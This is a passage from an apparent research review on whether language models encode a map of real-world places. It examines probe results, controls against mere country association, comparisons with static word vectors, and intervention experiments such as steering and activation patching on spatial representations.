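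More text about a country should help a model locate places there, but the probe itself could also produce some of the north–south pattern. Regression pulls predictions towards the mean location of the training places. At an R² of 0.7, predictions are on average only 70% as far from that mean as the true locations, so a town 60° south of it would be placed about 18° too far north, even if the model encodes its location as well as any other town's. The mean latitude of the world set is almost certainly well north of the equator, so southern places tend to have larger errors. This pull weakens as R² rises, and the correlation with latitude also weakened as R² rose. In Oceania, the jump in longitude at 180° adds to the error. Godey and colleagues did not separate these effects from differences in what the models encode.

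### Prompts

Gurnee and Tegmark compared several kinds of prompt with a baseline that contained nothing except the name:

| Text before or in the name | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A question asking for the latitude and longitude | Little or none |
| A hint that the place is in the United States or New York City | Little or none |
| Ten random tokens, different for each place | Clear loss |
| The name in capital letters | Smaller loss |

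The researchers had expected context to have little effect on the decoded coordinates. A model has no access to later text when it processes "Lima", so training should favour an activation useful for many continuations, including questions about location.

The damage from random tokens surprised the researchers. One likely cause is that the tokens varied from place to place. A fixed question shifts every activation in a similar way, and a probe trained on those activations can cancel a constant shift by adjusting its intercept. Ten random tokens that differ for each place shift each activation differently, so no single adjustment can cancel the shifts.

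Capital letters change how the tokenizer splits a name, which probably makes the pieces harder for the model to join. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar problem with misspellings. Llama-2-7B reconstructed more than 80% of ordinary words that were artificially split, but only about 40% of words with a typo.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the representations "fairly robust to changes in prompting". Their tests support this for short, sensible English text placed before a name. They appear to have trained a new probe for each prompt. If so, the result shows that coordinates can still be decoded under each prompt, but not that a probe trained with one prompt would work with another.

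Decoupes and Guille got a different result when they compared three prompts in French and English: a town's name alone, a question about where the town is, and a request for its coordinates. The question and the request both consistently gave more accurate decoded coordinates than the name alone. The request generally worked best, especially in French, with exceptions such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

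Several differences between the studies could explain this. Decoupes and Guille read only the final layer, which mainly prepares the prediction of the next token, so information about location may fade there unless the prompt makes it relevant. They also trained their probes on only 100 towns, so irrelevant variation between activations would do more harm. Their questions call each name a town, which helps with names like Nice and Tours that are also English words. Reading the middle layers with the same prompts would show how much the choice of layer matters.

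The advantage of French may come from French texts about French towns, so it doesn't show that the model has a separate map for each language. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found facts about cities in similar layers whatever the language of the question. When the researchers blended the activations for two languages, most models' accuracy was between their accuracies in the two languages. This suggests that the languages share much of the representation, although the test used facts such as a country's capital, not coordinates.

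### Names that several places share

The name "Paris" can refer to the city in France or to one in Texas, and *A Coherent Unsupervised Model for Toponym Resolution* (2018) notes that the GeoNames database lists 97 interpretations of it. Shared names are more common in some countries than in others. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* found that 56% of its 3,200 American place names also belong to another place in the United States, compared with 9% of its Brazilian names within Brazil.

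Probing studies have mostly avoided ambiguous place names. Gurnee and Tegmark dropped or relabelled many of them, so their scores are little evidence of how well a model handles ambiguity. Chen and colleagues added the district after the name, as in "London, Ontario", and averaged the activations over all the tokens. Their probe could therefore get the location from "Ontario" even if the model had not identified which London the text referred to.

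With no context, a model might represent an ambiguous name as a blend of the places that share it. If the activation for "London" were 90% the English city and 10% the Canadian one, a linear probe would put it at about 50.7° north, 8.2° west, in the sea south of Ireland. None of these studies tested whether such blending occurs. To test it, a researcher could train a probe on unambiguous names, then compare its predictions for "Paris", "France's Paris" and "Texas's Paris". All three end in the same word, so any difference between the predictions must come from the context. To rule out the probe just responding to "Texas", the researcher could check whether "Texas's Paris" lands near the real town, in the north-east of the state, or only near the middle of Texas.

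## Controls: how much of the decoded map is country and regional association

To estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from recognising which country or region a place is in, researchers scramble the coordinates, leave whole regions out of the probe's training, compare the probe with a predictor given only the country, and remove country identity from the activations.

### Scrambled labels

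The usual control comes from research on grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a flexible probe with enough training examples could learn a task by itself, so that its accuracy would reveal little about the activations. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

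A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real labels is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher.

This control is nearly uninformative for coordinates. As Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can beat chance on random labels only for words in its training data. Most words in a grammar test also occur in the training text, but a place name normally occurs only once in a geographic dataset, so every test name is new. A probe trained on shuffled coordinates can therefore do no better than guess the average position. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the best model for a control task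 memorises the training words and guesses the most frequent label for all others.

The shuffled coordinates in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* therefore ruled out little beyond what the separate test set already had. For places, high selectivity shows only that names and positions are related in some way, and country membership is enough to produce that relation. Barez and colleagues describe high selectivity more strongly, as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

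A better control would shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses equivalent controls for a probe that predicts whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so the probe could score well just by detecting position in the text. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position.

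The geographic version of the shuffle would swap coordinates among French towns. If a probe did better with the true coordinates than with the shuffled ones, the activations would have to encode something beyond the country.

### Three countries

A small example shows how little R² depends on order within countries. Suppose that three countries are centred at longitudes −100°, 0° and 100°, and that each has one town 10° west of its centre and one 10° east. The true longitudes are −110, −90, −10, 10, 90 and 110. Their mean is 0, and their squares add up to 40,600. A predictor that knows only the country answers −100, 0 or 100, and is always 10° off:

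R² = 1 − (6 × 10²) / 40,600 = 0.985

Other predictors make different errors:

| Predictor | R² | Order of towns within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the right country | 0.985 | None |
| Right order, but one country 30° too far east | 0.956 | Always right |
| Right country, but its two towns swapped | 0.941 | Always wrong |

By R², the predictor with no order beats the one with perfect order, and even swapping east and west in every country costs little.

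Barenholtz calculated that differences between countries account for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set. A predictor that is given each test place's true country, and predicts the average position of that country's training places, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The ridge probe on Llama-2-70B has an R² of 0.911. The comparison favors the predictor, because the probe isn't given the country. Still, it shows that an R² above 0.9 is no evidence that the decoded map orders places correctly within countries.

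### Leaving out a country

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem, and tested for it by leaving out one country at a time, training the probe on the rest and then locating the missing country's places. They did the same with American states and New York boroughs. These are the average proximity errors for Llama-2-70B, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Region left out | When included in training | When left out |
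|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The errors for countries and states roughly double or grow by half, but stay far below 0.5. The probe performs close to guessing for boroughs. Model size makes little difference for countries, with errors of 0.170 for Llama-2-7B and 0.156 for Llama-2-13B.

If countries had unrelated components in the activations, a probe trained without French places would have no weight for the French component and would place French towns near the average of its training places. The results count against this simple version of regional association, but not against one in which neighbouring countries share components, because the neighbours stay in the training set. With Spain left out, for example, the probe can still learn from Portugal, France and Latin America. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly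 concede that a hierarchy of features could cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted where the probe placed the countries left out of training. A country's predicted centre generally lay in the right direction from the average of the training places, but not in the right place. They take this as "weak evidence" that the probe extracts something the model has learned, but memorises the conversion from the model's own coordinates to latitude and longitude.

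Shared regional vocabulary could produce the same pattern. If the probe placed Chile partly by its resemblance to Argentina and Peru and partly by its resemblance to Spain, the estimate would fall between South America and Europe, in the right direction but not far enough away. The test would be more demanding if Chile's neighbours were left out too.

### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz removed each of five continents in turn. The table gives the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude for GloVe, averaged over the words of each name, and for activations from layer 19 of Llama-2-7B:

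| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

A typical place in the Americas lies near 85° west, so an eastward error of about 150° would put it near the longitude of Afghanistan. Llama-2-7B did even worse than GloVe on the Americas. Its clearest advantage over GloVe was on the longitude of Africa, where its error was about half as large.

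Pooled over all five held-out continents, R² for Llama-2-7B was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on a random split. R² was also negative for Pythia-2.8B and every kind of static vector. Barenholtz concludes that none of these representations generalises well to a held-out continent.

A probe can have a negative R² and still do better than a predictor that has no information about the missing region, because that predictor's R² is also below zero. In the three-country example, such a predictor uses the average of the other two countries. It predicts 50° for the country at −100°, 0° for the one at 0° and −50° for the one at 100°. The squared errors add up to 90,600, so R² is 1 − 90,600/40,600, or −1.23. This happens because leaving out a region always moves the average of the remaining places away from it. The −0.22 should therefore be compared with the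 score from predicting the training average for each continent, which must also be negative.

The test is also hard to pass. The Americas and Oceania lie at opposite ends of the longitude scale, so the probe has to predict values beyond most of those in its training set. The jump in longitude at 180° and any curvature in the activations make the test harder.

A less strict measure would be the correlation between predicted and true positions within the missing continent. It would show whether the predictions place Bogotá north of Lima even when they put both cities in the wrong hemisphere.

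All these tests withhold the region only from the probe, since the language model was trained on text about every continent. To test what a model can infer about places absent from its training data, researchers have to withhold the region from the model's own training, as Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*.

### Static vectors on the same places

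The main purpose of Barenholtz's paper is to compare language models with static vectors on identical places. The comparison includes entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which avoid the problem of shared names. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector, with latitude before longitude:

| Representation | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
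| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Both kinds of Wikipedia2Vec vector come from the same text and training, so the difference between them shows how much it helps to know which place a name refers to. Knowing this raises R² by 0.18 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude, enough to match Pythia-2.8B. Barenholtz infers that much of a language model's advantage over averaged word vectors comes from identifying the place.

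The entity vectors match Pythia only on R². Pythia's median error is less than half of theirs. Since R² depends on squared errors, a few predictions on the wrong continent can offset many good ones. Pythia evidently locates most places fairly well and a minority very badly, while the entity vectors make moderate errors more often. Llama-2-7B is clearly better than the entity vectors on both measures, with a median error less than a third of theirs.

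The entity vectors also have two advantages over a language model. Each vector is already tied to a specific place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, as does the dataset. So Barenholtz calls them an existence proof, not a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations can support an R² of 0.79, but not that Llama-2 relies on the same kind of associations.

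About 11% of the places have no entity vector, and their coordinates are harder to decode from every representation. R² for Llama-2-7B is about 0.90 on test places with an entity vector and 0.70 on those without.

Barenholtz argues that the language models' extra accuracy comes mostly from finding the right country. Within continents, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2-7B have a correlation of 0.80 with the true ones, compared with 0.33 for GloVe, but the predictor that uses only the country reaches 0.92. Within countries, the correlations for Llama-2-7B are much lower, though still reliably above those for Pythia and GloVe.

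Barenholtz also replaced each prediction from Llama-2-7B with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removes all predicted differences within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. On balance, the probe's distinctions between places in the same country therefore made its predictions less accurate.

A further analysis looked for words whose GloVe vectors are more similar to those of places further in one direction, such as east or south. Some words that don't specify a position showed this pattern. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were associated with places further east, "ucla" and "purdue" with places further west, and "mozambican" and "dengue" with places further south. Correlations between a word's similarity to place names and the places' coordinates were as high as 0.45.

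Barenholtz then removed the directions in the GloVe vectors that correspond to country names. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for random words matched for frequency. Removing the directions for compass words lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones did. Most of the accuracy remained after every removal, so the geographic signal is spread over many kinds of words, as Karkada and colleagues suggest by analogy with seasonal vocabulary.

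### Removing country identity

Static word vectors and language models could score well at decoding coordinates for different reasons. To measure the overlap, Barenholtz used ridge regression to predict each activation from the averaged word vector for the same name, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe to decode coordinates from the remainder. For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the coordinate and the word vectors, although the subtraction removed at most a third of the variance in the activations. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect, nor did using word vectors from the wrong places.

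The overlap might consist only of country identity, since both representations encode it. To test this, Barenholtz removed from the activations everything a linear regression could predict from the country alone. R² fell to 0.01 or less in both language models.

Any representation would show that fall, even a perfect map, so the fall isn't decisive. Suppose the activations in the three-country example contained each town's exact longitude. Subtracting the country average would leave each town with a value of −10 or 10, and the best R² from these values is 600/40,600, or 0.015. In the world set, differences within countries make up only 3% to 4% of the variance, so even predicting them perfectly would give an R² of at most about 0.04.

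The order of places within countries is more informative. After each removal, Barenholtz fitted a new probe and calculated the within-country correlation for latitude and longitude:

| What the probe reads | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
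| Country and word vectors removed | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 |

Removing country identity from the activations improves the decoded order of towns within each country. A probe on the full activations mostly learns to separate countries, because differences between countries account for nearly all the possible error, and weights that do this well can put the towns within a country in the wrong order. Without country identity, the probe has only position within countries to fit. The ordinary probe's low correlations therefore understate what the activations encode, which weakens the argument that language models do little more than sort places into countries.

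Removing word vectors as well lowers the correlations more than random removal does, so static associations account for part of the order within countries, but most of that order remains. Barenholtz interprets the overlap between the two representations as mostly country membership, plus some of the order within countries.

The order that remains after these controls could reflect a coordinate system or a set of finer associations. One set of weights orders places in many countries at once, as we would expect if a single direction tracked north everywhere. But many names in the dataset include a state or province, and with 4,096 numbers per activation, the weights could give each of these regions a separate offset. Large countries also dominate a correlation pooled across countries because their places lie furthest from the national average, so telling Alaska from Florida contributes far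 more than ordering the towns of Belgium. Averaged word vectors identify places poorly, so removing them leaves behind associations that an entity vector would have captured.

A researcher could settle much of this by combining two of the controls: remove country identity, train the probe on every country except Chile, and check whether it orders Chilean towns correctly from north to south. A direction for north shared across countries would still work in this test, but offsets for other countries' provinces would help little.

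Barenholtz also tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, which is far behind current models. Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results come from a model ten times larger, and bigger models may encode more detail within countries. The comparison with static vectors takes little enough compute to repeat on these bigger models.

### Does a statistical origin rule out a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark framed their study as a choice between "superficial statistics" and coherent representations of the real world, and concluded that models learn the latter. Some critics accepted this framing but argued for superficial statistics. In *Muddles about Models*, an October 2023 reply, Marcus argued that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is "no substitute for a map". Dallas and Austin appear together in sentences about Texas, and older methods had already recovered geography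 from such patterns. Marcus also pointed to a plot that placed many North American cities in the Atlantic.

The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than they seem, because regression pulls a probe's estimates towards the average of its training locations. For North American cities, that pull is out to sea, whether or not the model's own representation contains the same error.

Whether a structure learned from co-occurrence is a map depends on what it preserves, not on its origin. In the earlier examples with four towns, both structures came from co-occurrence. The leading eigenvector recovered the towns' order when association faded with distance, but only separated the countries when association depended on sharing a country.

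Conversely, a model could memorise every town's coordinates from an atlas as separate facts. The source would be geographic, but nothing in the model would be arranged like a map.

Results from word vectors therefore support two different conclusions, as the commenter gwern observed under jacob_drori's post about the globe. Someone who is sure that Word2Vec has no model of the world will conclude that decoding a map from a language model proves little, but a reader impressed by the decoded map could instead conclude that Word2Vec has a modest map as well.

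Gatti and colleagues take a position close to the second. They calculated a "linguistic latitude" for 25 European capitals by subtracting the similarity of each city's vector to the vector for "South" from its similarity to "North", and did the same for longitude with "East" and "West". They did not use a probe, so they supplied no coordinates. Across eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% in linguistic longitude. They conclude that learning by association can produce map-like representations without any specifically spatial mechanism. The result supports this in principle, but the map it produced is poor.

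Karkada and colleagues also treat a statistical origin as an explanation of the map, not a reason to dismiss it, and say that models trained only on text develop "a form of perceptual grounding". Their theory shows how text could produce a layout that preserves order and distance, but their evidence for places is limited to broad patterns across American states. GloVe's within-country correlations of 0.07 and 0.05 fit country labels better than a smooth decline with distance, although averaging the word vectors in a name probably hides some of the order.

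In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding of new places cannot establish that language models have internal models of the world. The paper does not claim that they lack such models, although its title might suggest this. Barenholtz asks researchers to report how far a language model outperforms static vectors, and whether the improvement reflects finer sorting of the same kind or a different kind of structure. Testing places whose described location conflicts with what their names suggest would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

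This standard is reasonable for claims based on decoding. But a result that static vectors can match may still reflect a map, since static vectors may themselves preserve some spatial relations. Current evidence suggests that Llama-2-7B preserves the positions of countries well, but the order of places within them only partially. No one has shown that the same directions work for a continent left out of the probe's training data.

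Even an accurate layout might play no part in what a model does. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match between a model's internal structure and the world is not enough for representation, because such matches are easy to find. The statistics of text resemble the world, so a model that exploits them will resemble the world as a side effect. For the layout to represent places, the model's later processing would have to depend on relations within it, and success at some task would have to depend on how well those relations match real geography. Williams compares this to place cells in rats, which fire at particular locations and may help the animal find short routes.

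Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus quotes, proposed asking the model for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly places in the Atlantic and one that it places correctly. If the model calculates distances from the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount. Davis strongly doubted that it would be. A correct answer would show that the model does not use the decoded position, though it might use a more accurate one that the probe misread.

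## Interventions on spatial neurons and activations

Interventions change a model's internal values, which Davis's proposal does not, so they test more directly whether the model uses a decoded location.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes something. A neuron is a single number that the model computes inside an MLP, so a researcher can ablate it by setting it to zero and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. It is also possible to ablate a direction in the activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, does this with the following formula, where d is a direction of length 1 and μ is the average activation:

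h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

If an activation h is (2, −1, 0.5), the average activation μ is (0.5, 0, 0) and the direction d is (1, 0, 0), then setting h's component along d to its average gives (0.5, −1, 0.5). Only the first number changes. If predictions about places then get worse, the model was using that direction for something, though not necessarily for location. If they don't get worse, another part of the model may have done the same job.

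Steering adds a direction instead, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αd

If adding a "north" direction to the activation for Lima makes the model state a more northerly latitude, later layers must respond to that direction. However, adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so researchers compare the result with the effect of adding random vectors of the same length. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, add a further check, in which steering towards Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, and steering towards Tokyo should do the reverse.

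Activation patching takes three runs. The model first processes a "clean" prompt, and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes a "corrupted" prompt that differs in the detail of interest. In the third run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activations at a chosen layer and token with the clean ones. If the output moves towards the clean output, the patched activations carry some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Patching uses activations from real text, so it is less likely than steering to push the model into a state it would never normally reach. However, it only shows where that information is and doesn't show how the model represents it.

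### Space neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a trained probe's weights. Such a neuron reads or writes information along roughly the direction the probe uses for latitude or longitude. When they projected the activations for place names onto these neurons' weights, the results followed the true coordinates for every kind of place in their datasets. The neurons had developed without any training on coordinates, and Gurnee and Tegmark call this "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses spatial features.

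The match with the probe is weaker evidence, because a neuron selected for its similarity to a probe is as ambiguous as the probe itself. If the probe works by adding up regional associations, a neuron that responds to tropical countries in general could also match the probe's latitude direction.

Gurnee and Tegmark set two space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia text that included articles about places. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the model's next-token prediction worsened most.

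With the first neuron set to zero, the correct token in seven of the ten contexts was a class in the Köppen climate system, either Aw (tropical savanna) or Am (tropical monsoon). The other three were a month and parts of two temperatures. The largest increase in loss was 2.1, so the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value. With the second neuron set to zero, the correct token was "Europe" in five contexts, including a sentence about Mount Etna, and "Western" or "Southern" in two more.

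The model evidently uses these neurons for some predictions about geography. But a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show the average effect, or whether zeroing other neurons in the same layer would have a similar effect. Most of the affected tokens are regional labels, as the association hypothesis would predict. Climate class depends on latitude, but six of the seven sentences had already called the climate tropical, so the model mainly had to supply the right code. Neither list shows the model putting a place in the wrong location.

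In a stronger test, Gurnee and Tegmark took a neuron that tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, set its activation to a range of values, and watched the model's predictions change. They used nine random neurons from the same layer as a control. They report no equivalent experiment on a space neuron.

Changing a single neuron may be a poor way to control what a model writes. Wu and colleagues studied 17 open models and found that increasing the activation of the neuron most selective for a concept damaged the text without introducing the concept. Directions spread over the whole activation worked better. Their Paris direction was the average activation for sentences about Paris minus a neutral baseline, and adding it turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower while the text stayed fluent. Changing the topic to Paris is different from changing where the model places Paris.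 They also decoded a world map from every model they tested, but did not intervene on it.

### Editing a city's coordinates

Chen and colleagues did edit decoded locations, in GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They used a trained probe to calculate which small change to a city's activation would most reduce the error L in its decoded location, and applied that change repeatedly:

new h = h − ∂L/∂h

Each step moves the decoded location closer to the true one. The comparisons were reversed steps, which move the decoded location farther away, and added random noise.

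The researchers first measured the effect of their interventions with a separate classifier, which they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last-layer activations. Its accuracy rose when the decoded locations moved closer to the truth, fell when they moved away, and did not change with random noise. In GPT-Neo, the researchers also moved Tokyo's decoded location to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina and Brazil and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

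The edit therefore survives to the last layer in a form that a classifier can read. That is still some way from use, because the researchers trained the classifier and the model does not need it to produce text. Their second experiment measured the model's own output. GPT-Neo had to complete a sentence saying which country a city is in, after 80 steps of editing at layer 12:

| Change in | Towards the true location | Away from it |
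|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.2 percentage points | −50 percentage points |
| Correct country among the top five answers | +0.35 percentage points | −70 percentage points |
| Score (logit) for the correct country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

The gains were tiny but statistically significant over 100 repetitions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so more accurate coordinates could help only a little, whereas removing the spatial information severely hurt its performance.

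The contrast could also come from the difference in the size of the edits. With a linear probe and squared error, each step is proportional to the current error, so steps towards the true location shrink and steps away from it grow. If each step changes the error by 5%, 80 steps towards the true location remove 98% of the error, while 80 steps away multiply it by about 50. An edit that large could stop the model from completing the sentence for reasons unrelated to geography. Random edits of the same size would test this, but Chen and colleagues report none for the second experiment.

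Both outcomes also concern countries. If the probe's directions are sums of country associations, moving Tokyo's representation towards that of Buenos Aires should raise the score for Argentina even if the model does not represent coordinates.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked models for numerical facts such as the longitude of a place or the birth year of a person. To find directions to edit, they used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for a few directions along which the activations vary together with a target, here the model's own answers. They then shifted the activations for 100 new people or places along these directions in 80 steps and recorded how the answers changed.

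In Llama-2-13B, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the stated value was 0.84 for birth years but only 0.55 for longitude. Editing along the direction for one property also changed the answers about other properties, with an average correlation of 0.58, so the intended effect on longitude was no stronger than a typical side effect. Some side effects are reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui also suggest that models may have directions for large and small numbers in general. An edit along one of those would make the model state a higher longitude without otherwise changing where it represents the place.

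Comparing two places avoids part of this problem because the answer is yes or no rather than a number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions such as whether Cairo's latitude is higher than Jerusalem's. They shifted the activation for the second place along the main latitude direction and counted how often the answer flipped. In equivalent tests on birth and death years, shifts along the corresponding direction flipped far more answers than shifts along a random one. The gap was much smaller for latitude, and the researchers concede that the direction may not matter for that property.

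This result is weak evidence against a map. Even with the best of ten prompts, the model answered only 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly before any editing, so it was hardly using latitude. The measure also counts changed answers in both directions, so it cannot show whether moving a place north makes the model more likely to say it is farther north than the other. Much stronger models now exist, and repeating the test on one that answers such questions reliably would be far more informative.

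### Patching "near" into a stated distance

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied the language of distance in Gemma 2 2B in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*. Their clean prompts said that a British town was "near the city of" and left the model to name the city. The corrupted prompts replaced "near" with one of 20 distances, from five to a thousand miles. They used 249 places in the United Kingdom with more than 50,000 people. They patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time.

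Several cities could be a correct answer, so the researchers compared the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

effect = divergence of corrupted from clean − divergence of patched from clean

A positive effect means patching made the output more like the output for "near". The effect was strongest in the early layers at the last token of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". It was weaker and spread over more layers at the tokens for "miles" and "from". Longer distances generally gave larger effects, but "a hundred miles" and "a thousand miles" were exceptions, perhaps because the model does not represent these round numbers as literal distances.

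De Sabbata and colleagues warn that the two kinds of prompt do not align token for token, because "near" is one token and every distance takes at least two. The saved activations therefore replace only part of the phrase. Padding the shorter prompt, or using "geographically near", gave no clear improvement. They describe the results as preliminary.

Patching an early layer is also nearly the same as replacing the word itself, so the change in output is unsurprising. The experiment helps locate where the model processes a stated distance. It doesn't test whether the model works out which cities are that far from the town, because the researchers did not alter the town's activation or check the distances to the cities the model named.

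### Objects in described scenes

Steering has worked better on scenes that a prompt describes. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They found a direction in the activations for each of six relations, added one of these directions just before the model answered, and asked where the object was. The answer matched the steered direction in 446 of 600 trials, or 74.3%:

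| Relation | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The researchers suspect that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens. This doesn't explain why steering worked worst for "behind", which is a single word.

They also found that the directions combine. After they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the sum of "above" and "right" pointed almost exactly the same way as the direction for "diagonally above and to the right", with a cosine similarity of 0.99. In the full activations, the similarity was only 0.39. It is also uncertain whether the model uses these directions, because an edit at the last token, just before the answer, could simply make the word "above" more likely. A better test would move the cup and then ask about its position relative to a third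 object.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) intervened earlier in the processing. One task gave Qwen2.5-7B a starting position and a list of moves, and asked for the final position. Patching in activations that represented a different position shifted the answers towards the matching outcome, most strongly at layers 14 to 18 and only slightly at the final layers. This is better evidence that the model uses these representations, since the edit came before it had settled on an answer.

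They also used sparse autoencoders to find features related to space. Removing the most important ones lowered accuracy by 14.5% on the task with moves and by 29% on a task about which way someone faces after several turns. Removing unrelated features made almost no difference. The 29% drop is hard to interpret because the model was right only 23% to 28% of the time on that task, close to chance, and linear probes found almost no information about direction.

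Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were common to different kinds of task. If abstract spatial tasks have so little in common inside the model, success with "left" and "above" is a poor guide to geography. The model can read where a cup is from the prompt and only has to keep track of it for a few words, but it has to have learned the location of Lima in training. "Left" also depends on the viewpoint, unlike "north", which is fixed to the Earth. There may be only six possible answers for a scene, while the thousands of positions on a map have to be consistent with one another. Researchers could test for a connection by adding the "above" direction to the activation for Lima and checking whether the model's answers put the city further north.

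### Moving a place on the map

Williams's criterion is that a model's later processing must depend on relations within a layout. He discusses an experiment in which researchers extracted the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model. Adding the same vector to "China" produced "Beijing", although the edit had no effect in 37% of cases. Later layers can evidently use the relation between a country and its capital, but no one appears to have shown the same for distance and direction between real places.

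The missing experiment would move one place and check everything that should follow. Suppose a researcher edits the activation for Madrid so that its decoded location moves 10° north, to the coast of Devon in England. If the model calculates its answers from one map, they should change together:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from Madrid to Paris | 1,050 km | 470 km |
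| Distance from Madrid to Lisbon | 500 km | 1,370 km |
| Direction of Madrid from Paris | South-south-west | West-north-west |
| Is Madrid closer to Toledo or Exeter? | Toledo | Exeter |

An edit that changes Madrid's location in the model should leave its language and currency the same. If the model then answers that people in Madrid speak English and pay in pounds, the edit has probably changed regional associations, not just location. Random edits of the same size should not produce the pattern in the table.

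If only some of these changes occurred, that would suggest the model stores separate facts. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, developed a method for distinguishing two ways a model might represent relations stated in a prompt, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The model might give each person a position in one coordinate system as it processes the text, or it might store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it.

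To test this, the researchers replaced the activations for the second statement with those from a prompt that began "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. If Carol's activations encoded her position in the family tree, the model should now treat her as a sister, but it mostly still treated her as a granddaughter. It must have combined the original first link with the second link after the question came. This pattern was typical across 11 models and 14 kinds of relation, including orderings such as who is older. Some answers, especially about families, did shift towards the one that fits the replacement prompt.

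These models learned the relations from a single prompt, so the result does not show how they store geography learned during training. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports stronger evidence of a usable map, including a direction that steers a simulated taxi north or south, but its model was trained on routes.

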